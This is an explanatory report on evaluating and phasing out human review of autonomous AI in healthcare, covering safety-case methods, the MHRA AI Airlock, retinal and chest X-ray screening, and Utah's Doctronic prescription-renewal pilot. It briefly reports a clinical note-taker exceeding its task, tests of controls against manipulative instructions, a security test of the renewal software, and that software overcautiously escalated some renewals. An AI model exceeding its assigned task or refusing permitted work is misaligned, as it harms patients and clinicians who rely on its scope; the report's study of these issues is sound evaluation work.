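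1. **Scope.** The bank describes what the model does, where it works and how it could contribute to the hazard.
2. **Requirements.** It turns the hazard into a measurable target, such as detecting at least 99 per cent of messages that mention a death, however the customer words them.
3. **Data.** It shows that the examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Engineers develop the model and record the choices that affect the target.
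5. **Verification.** Testers check the target with examples that the engineers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The bank connects the model to its other systems and tests whether the whole process still sends these customers to an officer.

At each stage, the bank fills in a standard argument template that links a claim, its context and its evidence. The six arguments make up the safety case for the model. The bank still needs evidence for the parts outside the model, including the $50 limit in the payment system. If it buys the model from another company, it may have little evidence for the data and learning stages and will have to rely more on its own tests.

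For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked two healthcare manufacturers to appraise the method. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care. Each took part in three one-hour workshops. Both were confident that they could carry out the first stage, and Laher and colleagues concluded that the method suits healthcare if it comes with additional guidance.

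Both manufacturers already measured performance, but neither explicitly derived its targets from the hazards of the wider system. They largely treated a more accurate model as a safer one. The review also found that AMLAS has no stage after deployment and does not explicitly require tests for unfairness to particular patient groups.

This is weak evidence that the method works. The manufacturers discussed AMLAS but did not build a safety case with it, so the review cannot show whether AMLAS prevents harm. The review's authors included employees of the manufacturers, NHS Digital and the University of York. The programme that developed AMLAS funded the work.

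*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, filled some of these gaps. It warns that a high-performing model may still be unsafe, because it may do well on typical cases of a disease but badly on rare variants that are scarce in its data. It also asks developers to set a requirement for *data drift*, a difference between the development data and the data the system receives in service.

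A safety case should also include the assumptions behind its figures. The bank's estimate of 0.25 per cent assumes that only 2 per cent of disputes are outside the ODD. The MHRA advises developers to identify assumptions that may not hold in service, including those about user behaviour and data quality, and to decide before release how to monitor them.

### Who should test

Developers know where their system is likely to fail, which makes them good at finding faults. But they also want it to pass, and they may unintentionally adjust it to suit familiar test cases. Somebody else should therefore measure the error rate, using cases the developers have not seen. However, in the AMLAS review, the manufacturer of a system that predicts unplanned care said that extra data for verification might be hard to obtain.

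The MHRA report also calls for independent data when a regulator compares products with a shared benchmark. If developers have trained a system on the benchmark, a high score may show only that the system has learned those examples. Even an independent national benchmark may not replace tests at the site that will use the system, because scanners, staining and patients differ between hospitals. The mammography company runs its model on data from each new site and adjusts the model if necessary. The company would then need further cases from that site to test the adjusted version.

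Specialists can do more here than supply the right answers. The healthcare guidance recommends involving clinicians in describing how care is delivered, setting safety requirements, judging whether the data are adequate and testing the finished system in practice. At the bank, an officer who works with bereaved customers may suggest test messages an engineer would not think of.

Taking part in a regulator's programme does not make a test independent. According to MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026), the regulator advised on the questions and methods, but the developers ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves.

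### What the AI Airlock found

The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. One of them, TORTUS, listens to medical consultations and writes clinical notes. Its developers tested two safety controls in a virtual environment and then in a *shadow run*, in which the system processes real cases without affecting what happens to them. The control that removes invented content worked well in both. The other, which prevents users from manipulating the software with deceptive instructions, kept TORTUS within its task more often in the virtual test but had no significant effect in the shadow run, where clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it.

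TORTUS nevertheless went beyond its task in ordinary use. It is intended to document consultations, not to help with diagnosis. About 39 per cent of real notes showed some evidence of content outside that purpose without active controls, compared with 20 per cent with them. The control against manipulation had no significant effect in real use, so other controls presumably account for most of the fall. Either rate would be far too high for unsupervised operation if the extra content could influence treatment.

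A bank could run its agent the same way, letting it process live disputes while officers still make the decisions. This gives a realistic mix of cases without putting customers at risk. But it cannot show how customers would respond to the agent's messages, or whether they would learn to describe an $80 fee as two smaller ones.

Some participants in the pilot's workshops proposed "no-go areas", where an error could do severe harm and language models should not act without human oversight, regardless of test results. They would allow supervised use for work such as summarising records, and put administrative support in the lowest-risk group.

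UK policy now gives more weight to evidence gathered after release. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page announces a third phase, launched on 6 October 2026, with longer-term testing. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that on the same day the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI and committed to stronger checks on products already in use.

Developers also need to know when a change makes earlier test results out of date. MHRA found that they cannot tell this from the type of technical change alone. For example, the makers of DeepX AI, which assesses skin lesions for cancer, explored reducing clinicians' confirmation of its results in stages. That would require no change to the model, but could change the risk to patients and the assumptions behind the product's approval. The bank faces a similar change when it stops having officers approve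 refunds. If its earlier results counted only the errors that reached customers, the bank has to add the errors that officers caught before it can estimate how the agent will perform alone.

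## Reading medical images without a specialist

Image reading is the best-documented work that AI systems do without specialist review. The task can be defined unusually narrowly, with one kind of image, a stated group of patients, a quality check and two or three permitted results. Developers can also test a system on thousands of stored images before any patient depends on it.

### The boundary of IDx-DR

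IDx-DR lets primary-care staff check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness but often has no early symptoms. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for photographs from one model of camera.

The system reports only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. This category includes macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. American eye doctors' guidelines use the same threshold, recommending yearly checks for people with no or mild retinopathy and an assessment for treatment for everyone else.

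The operator takes two photographs of each eye. A separate algorithm checks the focus, exposure, colour and area covered, and reports within seconds whether the images are good enough. In the trial that led to authorisation, an operator who failed three times to get usable images gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times. If those attempts also failed, the system reported insufficient quality and made no diagnosis.

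Usable images produce one of two results, quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The doctor should refer the patient to an eye specialist if the result is positive, and otherwise test again in 12 months. Under the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the practice must retest or refer patients immediately if they get no result. Those patients should see an eye specialist if eye drops have not helped, because a cataract or severe retinopathy may be spoiling the image.

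### The pivotal trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 adults at ten American primary-care practices. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of retinal thickness, and experts in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the system's result. The experts saw more of the retina than the system did, so the trial compared the system with a fuller examination, not just with an expert reading of the same pictures.

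The maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. To find enough cases, the researchers had recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes. After adjusting for this, they reported that the system detected 87.2 per cent of cases (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 per cent of other patients (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent, although the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8 per cent.

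Of the 581 patients with a negative result, 25 (4.3 per cent) had the disease. Most of these missed cases were not the most dangerous kind. The system detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy. The next yearly test may catch a missed case, but only if the patient returns.

The system gave a result for 96.1 per cent of the patients whom the experts could grade. Of the other 33, ten had more than mild retinopathy. A practice that treated "no result" as "no disease" would therefore miss 35 of the 208 patients with more than mild retinopathy (17 per cent), compared with 25 (12 per cent) if it referred everyone without a result.

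Specialists also miss retinopathy. In earlier studies cited in the trial report, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33 to 73 per cent of cases. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports that only 30 to 40 per cent of people with diabetes in smaller American health systems and low-income city populations have the recommended yearly check. Without an automated reading, however imperfect, the others may get no reading at all.

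### Use outside the trial

A German diabetes hospital had far more trouble getting results. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital's staff could not photograph 10.5 per cent of 875 patients, and that the system rejected the images of another 26.1 per cent. But the hospital used IDx-DR well outside the boundary the FDA had set. Patients were 8 to 92 years old, some had already had laser treatment on the retina, and some images came from a second model of camera. Staff also gave no eye drops and did not retake rejected images.

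The lack of drops may explain much of the difference. About a quarter of the patients in the American trial needed them, and without them around 27 per cent would have had no result. In the German study, the system could diagnose only 32 per cent of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 millimetres.

Image quality also depended on the operator's practice. The proportion of a medical student's images that were unusable fell from 46.9 per cent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8 per cent after a break of more than six months. A hospital could therefore require the system's operators to have recent practice as well as initial training.

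When the German system did give a grade, it matched an eye doctor's examination in 54.2 per cent of patients. It reported more severe disease than the doctor in 41.0 per cent and less severe disease in 4.8 per cent. Some of the higher grades may have been correct, given how much retinopathy doctors miss. But ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs also often chose a lower grade than the system, so disease missed during the examination is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Overestimates are safer for patients than underestimates, but they send more people to specialists unnecessarily.

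Several companies now sell such systems. The FDA's *TPLC* device database lists AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk as makers. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* reports that Eyenuk's EyeArt had a sensitivity of about 96 per cent and a specificity of 88 per cent in a trial with 942 patients. AEYE's system works with a handheld camera and gave a result for more than 99 per cent of patients. Digital Diagnostics has also tested a handheld version that needs only one image per eye, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

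Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its original system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. That figure shows how widely the system has been adopted but not whether patients benefit. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies of AI eye screening measure diagnostic accuracy and not what happens to patients afterwards.

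### What an authorisation covers

Regulators authorise a medical device for an *intended use*, a statement of what it does and for whom. The device's risk depends on both that use and the software. The 2021 paper by Abramoff and colleagues describes the international scheme, which rates risk by how serious the condition is and whether the output informs a clinician, drives the next step in care, or diagnoses or treats the patient.

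IDx-DR was the first device of its kind, so the FDA created a new category with conditions that later products must also meet. Makers must test how results vary with the operator and the camera, provide training, and show how that training affects users. They must also write a protocol that states how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, a change of that size requires a new submission before the new version is sold. The FDA (2022) cleared version 2.3 by comparing it with devices already on the market.

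Two chest X-ray products show how intended use limits what an AI system may do without a specialist. Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 has a CE mark (the sign that a product meets European requirements) for detecting abnormalities, but not for declaring an X-ray normal without a radiologist. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, obtained the first CE mark for autonomously reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. ChestLink is in class IIb, a higher risk class than Lunit's IIa.

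### How a threshold trades missed findings for workload

In autonomous chest X-ray reporting, the system signs off images that it scores as very likely normal, and radiologists read the rest. The hospital or the maker must choose the minimum score for sign-off.

Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, measured the effect of that choice with the Lunit software, on 1,670 stored X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software gives each of ten abnormalities a score from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the highest of these from 100 to obtain a "normality" score, so an image whose highest abnormality score was 4 would score 96. Three radiologists had classified every image independently. The results at two thresholds were:

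| | Cautious threshold | Maker's default |
|---|---|---|
| Images signed off | 314 | 753 |
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant findings | 45 | 202 |
| Relevant but not urgent findings | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent findings | 4 | 28 |
| Critical findings | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in number of X-rays to report | 15.1% | 36.2% |

The percentages in the last row include 410 bedside, children's and incomplete X-rays, which radiologists would still read. Radiologists' reporting time would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of X-rays they read, because normal X-rays are the quickest to report.

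Moving from the cautious threshold to the default would spare radiologists another 439 images, but the system would miss another 24 urgent findings. That is one missed finding for every 18 additional images, compared with one in 79 among the first 314. The average for all 753 images, one in 27, doesn't show how quickly the risk rises as the threshold falls.

The formula for the value of review can be applied to each group of images separately. Suppose a radiologist's report costs $10 and identifies 80 per cent of urgent findings. For the additional 439 images, review is worth its cost if a missed urgent finding causes more than about $230 of harm on average. For the first 314, the threshold is about $980.

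Even the higher figure looks small beside the harm of a missed cancer, but the four missed findings were not equally serious. One was a mass near the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. Another was a lymph node that an earlier scan had shown to be stable. The third was a small patch that no scan confirmed, and the fourth was suspected minor scarring from tuberculosis. If only the mass matters, the break-even figure for the first group rises to about $3,900. These estimates are rough because there were so few misses. Even with no misses in 314 images, the true rate could have been nearly 1 per cent.

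The price of a report is therefore a weak reason to stop reviewing these images. The shortage of radiologists is a better reason, because radiologists can use the time saved on normal X-rays for patients who are waiting. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Findings missed in X-rays signed off without a radiologist have to be weighed against earlier diagnoses for other patients. The Dutch study did not measure whether those patients were diagnosed earlier.

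### How strong the wider evidence is

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of systems that separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid evidence assessment (a quicker form of systematic review). The combined sensitivity was 97.8 per cent (confidence interval 94.8 to 99.1). At that sensitivity, if 45 per cent of X-rays were abnormal, the systems would miss about 99 abnormal images in every 10,000 X-rays read. The combined specificity was 94.8 per cent, but its confidence interval ran from 53.0 to 99.7, so the studies are a poor guide to how much work a new hospital would save.

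The review reports that systems signed off 42.3 per cent of images on average, but this average mixes shares of normal images with shares of all images. For the Dutch study it uses 53 per cent, the share of normal images that the software recognised at the cautious threshold. The software signed off only 18.8 per cent of all the images analysed. The 28 per cent for a Danish study is also a share of normal images, whereas the 54.8 per cent for a large Moscow study is a share of all images.

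A system can also sign off a high share of images and still perform poorly. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the system signed off 99.8 per cent but missed a third of the abnormal ones. Abnormalities were so rare that it could clear almost everyone and still nearly always be right.

The Moscow study is the only large one from routine practice. It covered 575,549 screening X-rays. The system missed 290 abnormal ones, and costs fell by 43.7 per cent. Vasilev led both the study and the review that features it prominently, so independent replication would be valuable. AI has also outperformed radiologists in some comparisons. In the Danish study, the system detected 99.1 per cent of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3 per cent for the original clinical reports.

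Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and five of the 11 studies as at high risk of bias. They also found higher sensitivity in general populations than among hospital patients, although the Indian system did badly in a general population. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a result from screening healthy people will hold in its emergency department.

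### Legal and practical objections in the UK

British law does not currently allow autonomous reporting of X-rays, according to Nash and colleagues. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a human operator to take final responsibility for each report. They also define a report as a clinical evaluation that includes the implications of the findings, and those implications may depend on the patient's symptoms. Article 22 of the UK's data protection law also lets people opt out of significant decisions made solely by automated means, so a hospital would have to tell patients that it uses such a system and keep a radiologist available for those who refuse it.

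Nobody has settled who would be liable for a missed finding. The instructions for existing radiology products usually make the clinician responsible, but that is hard to justify if no clinician saw the image. Some argue that the manufacturer should be liable, and others that the hospital should. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability by contract, which offers one model, though *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement exceptional.

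Without radiologists, a hospital also loses the reports it would normally use to check the system. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the system classifies as normal. This would also keep radiologists familiar with normal images. If they see only abnormal ones, they may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees may never acquire it. Without the easy images, the remaining work would also be harder and more tiring.

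A cautious threshold causes the system to flag many normal X-rays as possibly abnormal. Nash and colleagues cite systems with sensitivities above 99 per cent but specificities of only 28 to 67 per cent. If radiologists see the system's results, some patients may have unnecessary tests. Low public support is another difficulty. In a survey that the paper cites, 80 per cent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 per cent supported autonomous AI.

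Nash and colleagues still consider autonomous reporting feasible in the short term. They want the professions, regulators, manufacturers and patients to agree on safety thresholds and on what an amendment to the radiation rules would require.

### Measuring bones and looking for disease

BoneXpert performs a more limited task than declaring an image normal. It estimates a child's *bone age* from an X-ray of the hand. Bone age is a measure of how mature the skeleton is, and doctors use it to investigate growth problems. The Danish company Visiana launched the software in 2009, aiming to replace the human rating completely.

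*Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) describes how software that estimates bone age from X-rays rejects unsuitable images. The software estimates an age for each bone separately. It discards a bone that looks unlike those in its training data, or whose estimated age differs too much from the average. The permitted difference is 2.4 years for children over seven and shrinks steadily to 1.2 years at birth. If fewer than eight bones remain, the software rejects the whole image. Otherwise it averages the ages of the remaining bones. It rejects about 3 per cent of X-rays in the authors' practice.

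This check works because a hand contains many bones, and the age estimated from each should be similar. A retinal photograph or a chest X-ray does not provide repeated measurements like these. An error in bone age is also usually less serious than a missed cancer.

Most radiologists who use BoneXpert still look at the image. In a survey of European users, 97 of 282 replied, and only 17 of them had stopped looking. Sixty per cent said they needed to check for signs of disease, such as abnormal bone development. Few distrusted the bone age measurement, since 40 per cent never overrode it and another 43 per cent did so in fewer than one case in twenty. The lead author works for Visiana, which makes BoneXpert, and people who had bought the software may favour it. The paper nevertheless advises doctors in other specialties not to bypass the radiologist, because the X-ray may show something other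 than bone age.

### Why "normal" is not a simple category

Studies disagree about what counts as a normal chest X-ray. One that shows an old rib fracture or a pacemaker is not strictly normal, but the finding may need no action. At the cautious threshold in the Dutch study, 81 per cent of the images signed off were strictly normal, and 95 per cent were either normal or had only clinically irrelevant findings. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

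A system can also miss abnormalities it was not designed to find. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that this may explain the missed lung mass, because the Lunit software checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. In the IDx-DR trial, eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system gave six of them a negative result. IDx-DR does not test for glaucoma, so the result was not necessarily wrong, but a patient could easily take it to mean that their eyes were healthy. The system's report should therefore name the disease it rules out and avoid the word "normal".

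In skin-lesion triage, the choice of which lesions to photograph may limit what an AI system can detect. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of suspicious lesions to help decide which patients need a dermatologist. Even if it assesses a mole on the arm perfectly, it cannot detect a melanoma on the back that nobody photographed. A clinic that discharges patients based on such an assessment needs somebody to check for other lesions first.

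A correct reading can still lead to the wrong decision if the clinical history is missing. For example, Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Jia and colleagues propose using such information to decide which cases the AI should handle. A hospital could add the reason for the X-ray to the ODD and have a radiologist read the X-ray whenever cancer is suspected or the request form gives no reason.

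Earlier images can change what a finding means. A faint shadow matters more if it was absent a year ago, and less if it has not changed for ten years, as with the lymph node in the Dutch study. The Lunit software does not compare an X-ray with previous ones. A hospital using a system with that limitation could restrict it to patients who have no earlier chest images, or require a radiologist whenever an earlier report describes something that needs follow-up.

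## Withdrawing review in stages: prescription renewal in Utah

Software that renews prescriptions has to rely largely on what patients tell it, unlike software that reads retinal photographs, which receives the same kind of image every time. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Physicians check every renewal at first and, if the pilot goes well, will later check only a sample.

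Doctronic wrote the safety plan, and two state bodies agreed to it. One is the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which Utah's legislature created in 2024 and which arranges for companies to test AI products under relaxed rules. The other is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses physicians and other professionals. The state has published the contract, so outsiders can read the task boundary and see where it is incomplete.

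### The boundary in the contract

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. It lets the software renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance. A schedule lists the 192 drugs the software may renew, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and medicines for high blood pressure.

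Patients first prove their identity through an outside verification company and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name in the photo matches the patient's and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

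If the software cannot match the name or read the label, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support. It does not escalate the case to a physician, even though someone who has run out of medicine may need one. However, patients may ask for a physician at any point.

The software then works through eight steps:

1. Confirm the drug, dose, frequency and how the patient takes it.
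2. Establish which condition it treats.
3. Ask whether it is working.
4. Ask about side effects.
5. Check for interactions with other medicines and supplements.
6. Ask about recent changes in health and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
7. Confirm allergies.
8. Ask about symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

The software can check the first step against the label and Surescripts, but most of the other steps depend on the patient's answers. Step 6 covers whether the patient has had a test, not the result. A patient with early kidney disease may feel well, so even honest answers may not reveal it.

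If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software approves it. It escalates cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or raise a safety concern. Each renewal is labelled as coming from an AI system, and pharmacists can also send a case to a Doctronic physician. Pharmacists can therefore still stop a renewal after physicians withdraw, although the contract does not require them to repeat the assessment.

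### Thresholds without numbers

The contract requires escalation when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" but does not state them. Patients may have only a "limited number" of refills before they must see a clinician, and that number isn't given either. An auditor could check whether a renewed drug was on the list, but not whether the software should have escalated the case.

The benchmarks for the pilot itself have no pass marks either. They include the share of requests the software approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy. The approval rate is also an odd measure of safety, since software can raise it by approving requests that it should escalate.

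According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state publishes each agreement so that the public can see the standard, and a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. Doctronic's published contract does not give the public enough information to tell whether the company has missed a benchmark.

The drug list is also less detailed than a British patient group direction, which must state doses and which patients are excluded. It gives each drug's name, class and one or two uses. The missing doses matter less because the software may only repeat an existing prescription. But the list does not exclude any patients on grounds such as age or pregnancy. It also includes a cough medicine and a combined cold remedy, although the state has described the pilot as renewing drugs for chronic conditions.

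### Three phases

The original contract withdraws review as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review every decision.

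Reports also differ on whether the figure of 250 applies to the whole pilot or to each class of drug. The contract applied it to the first 250 patients in total. According to its FAQ, the office has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must also approve the move to phase two.

The new rule better tests less common drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs are anticoagulants or antiplatelets, which prevent blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 requests would have been for these drugs. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians must now approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance. But one patient may account for several prescriptions, and even if 250 prescriptions in a group contained no errors, the group's true error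 rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent.

In phase two, a wrong renewal can reach the patient before a physician sees it. This is less dangerous for a drug the patient has taken safely for years, because a physician who reads the case the next day can still stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply. A patient on an anticoagulant who has started to bleed may not be able to wait until the next day. The contract sets no deadline for the later review and includes no procedure for a physician to recall a renewal.

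Most renewals in phase three would be unsupervised. Suppose the software issues 2,000 in a month and four contain a serious error. A 5 per cent sample has about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 per cent sample has a 34 per cent chance. The state would probably hear of these errors first from patients or pharmacists. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of.

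### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report the percentages from the state's data sheet. Neither gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 per cent of the time and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 per cent. Physicians agreed with 69 per cent of the escalations and considered the rest too cautious.

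Physicians agreed with the software on about 85 of every 100 requests. They found it too cautious on about nine and too ready to renew on six or seven. Those six or seven patients would have received their medicine without further questions if no physician had been checking.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually considered the renewal appropriate. At least one of the two supported the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. This figure is biased upwards because the second physician could only add approvals. If second physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and objected to 9 per cent, as the first physicians did, they would have raised new objections in 6 per cent of cases, because they shared the first physician's objection in 3 per cent. Both physicians would then have supported 85 per cent of the renewals.

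The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of their disagreements with the software reflect differences among physicians rather than software errors.

The missing sample size also matters. If the 91 per cent came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 84 to 95 per cent. With 250, the range would be 87 to 94 per cent.

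Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the company benefits if the pilot advances. The physicians were also checking decisions the software had already made, which can encourage automation bias. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Even independent reviewers could miss errors if they saw only what the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, both the software and the physician might approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. To find such errors, evaluators would have to compare the interviews with patients' full medical records or contact patients weeks later.

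The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between its software and physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately manipulating the software, but the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

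Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the software no longer escalated any of the cases in which physicians considered it too cautious, coverage would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent. But it might also approve some requests that it now rightly escalates, so the May results would no longer apply. According to the state's data sheet, overcaution was welcome in a new system and the office was in no hurry to reduce it.

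### The Medical Licensing Board asks for suspension

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the software was available to the public. It argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects or interactions. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or less effective treatment for months or years.

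The state refused the next day. The directors of the licensing division and the AI office explained in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it. They invited the Board, which is advisory, to examine the results and help assess future proposals.

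That answers the Board's concern about phase one, but not its concern about what happens once physicians stop approving each renewal. In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". In its reply, the state promised that the software would have to show consistent safety in phase one before moving on. Without a published pass mark, the Board could not know what the state would accept as proof.

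The Board had little national guidance to draw on. At its June meeting, a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician, and that the federation had written none for autonomous use. According to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026), one member, James Sutton, remarked that the work had begun with how to do this rather than whether to. The Board and the AI office have since formed a joint working group.

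### Access to medical records

On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered another criticism, that the software did not have patients' full medical records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that Surescripts dispensing records are a poor substitute. They show which drugs a patient collected, but a full record may also show falling blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a hospital letter stopping a drug.

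The office considered three options. Under the strict option, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with one of its clinicians. Under the middle option, Doctronic would recommend these steps and ask patients for a reason if they declined. The third option was to change nothing. The office chose the middle option, partly because, by one estimate, about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

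That figure overstates how many people the strict option would have excluded. People without a regular doctor could still have taken the free appointment, so the rule would have excluded only those who refused it and had no retrievable record. The memorandum gives no estimate of their number.

### Laboratory tests and higher-risk drugs

The office also asked for changes to several drugs on the list, after consulting clinical experts:

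| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythm | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and invasive procedures, and escalate any "yes". Limit the first fill to 30 days. Require a physician visit with a kidney test at about day 90, a physician's review twice a year, and current laboratory values on file |
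| Methylprednisolone and prednisone, which are corticosteroids | Never automatically renew a short course with a decreasing dose. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Require a basic blood test within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and electrolytes |

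These conditions conflict with the memorandum's argument. To justify making record access optional, the office claims that the list already excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring" and concludes that a full record would add little safety for the drugs that remain. Yet it asks for laboratory results for some of those drugs. The memorandum also describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both kinds of drug are on the list.

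The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to drugs such as warfarin and lithium, which need frequent blood tests to keep the dose safe. Neither is on the list. But a patient on chlorthalidone still needs some tests, so the case for making record access optional is weak for that patient.

The two policies are also hard to combine. If a patient taking apixaban declines both the record search and the appointment, the software has no obvious source for the required laboratory values and would have to refuse or escalate the renewal. The office has therefore in effect chosen something close to the strict option for that drug.

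Software can easily check whether and when a patient had a test, but the memorandum gives no acceptable range for the results. A written procedure would need to set one or require a physician to read every result. Otherwise, a patient with a dangerously low potassium level could meet the requirement to have a test on file.

The office removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in a headache medicine. Its FAQ mentions both removals and the new rule for phase two, but not the laboratory conditions. The state's slides refer more generally to improved record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs.

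### How informed are ordinary renewals?

The memorandum's best argument is that ordinary renewals often rest on limited information too. In busy practices, a clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen. Utah also lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

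The memorandum's account of renewals is closer to common practice than the Board's letter, which describes how they should work. If the alternative is a hurried approval or no medicine, software that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. The memorandum cites estimates linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The pilot has not shown how many of these deaths it could prevent, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost or side effects.

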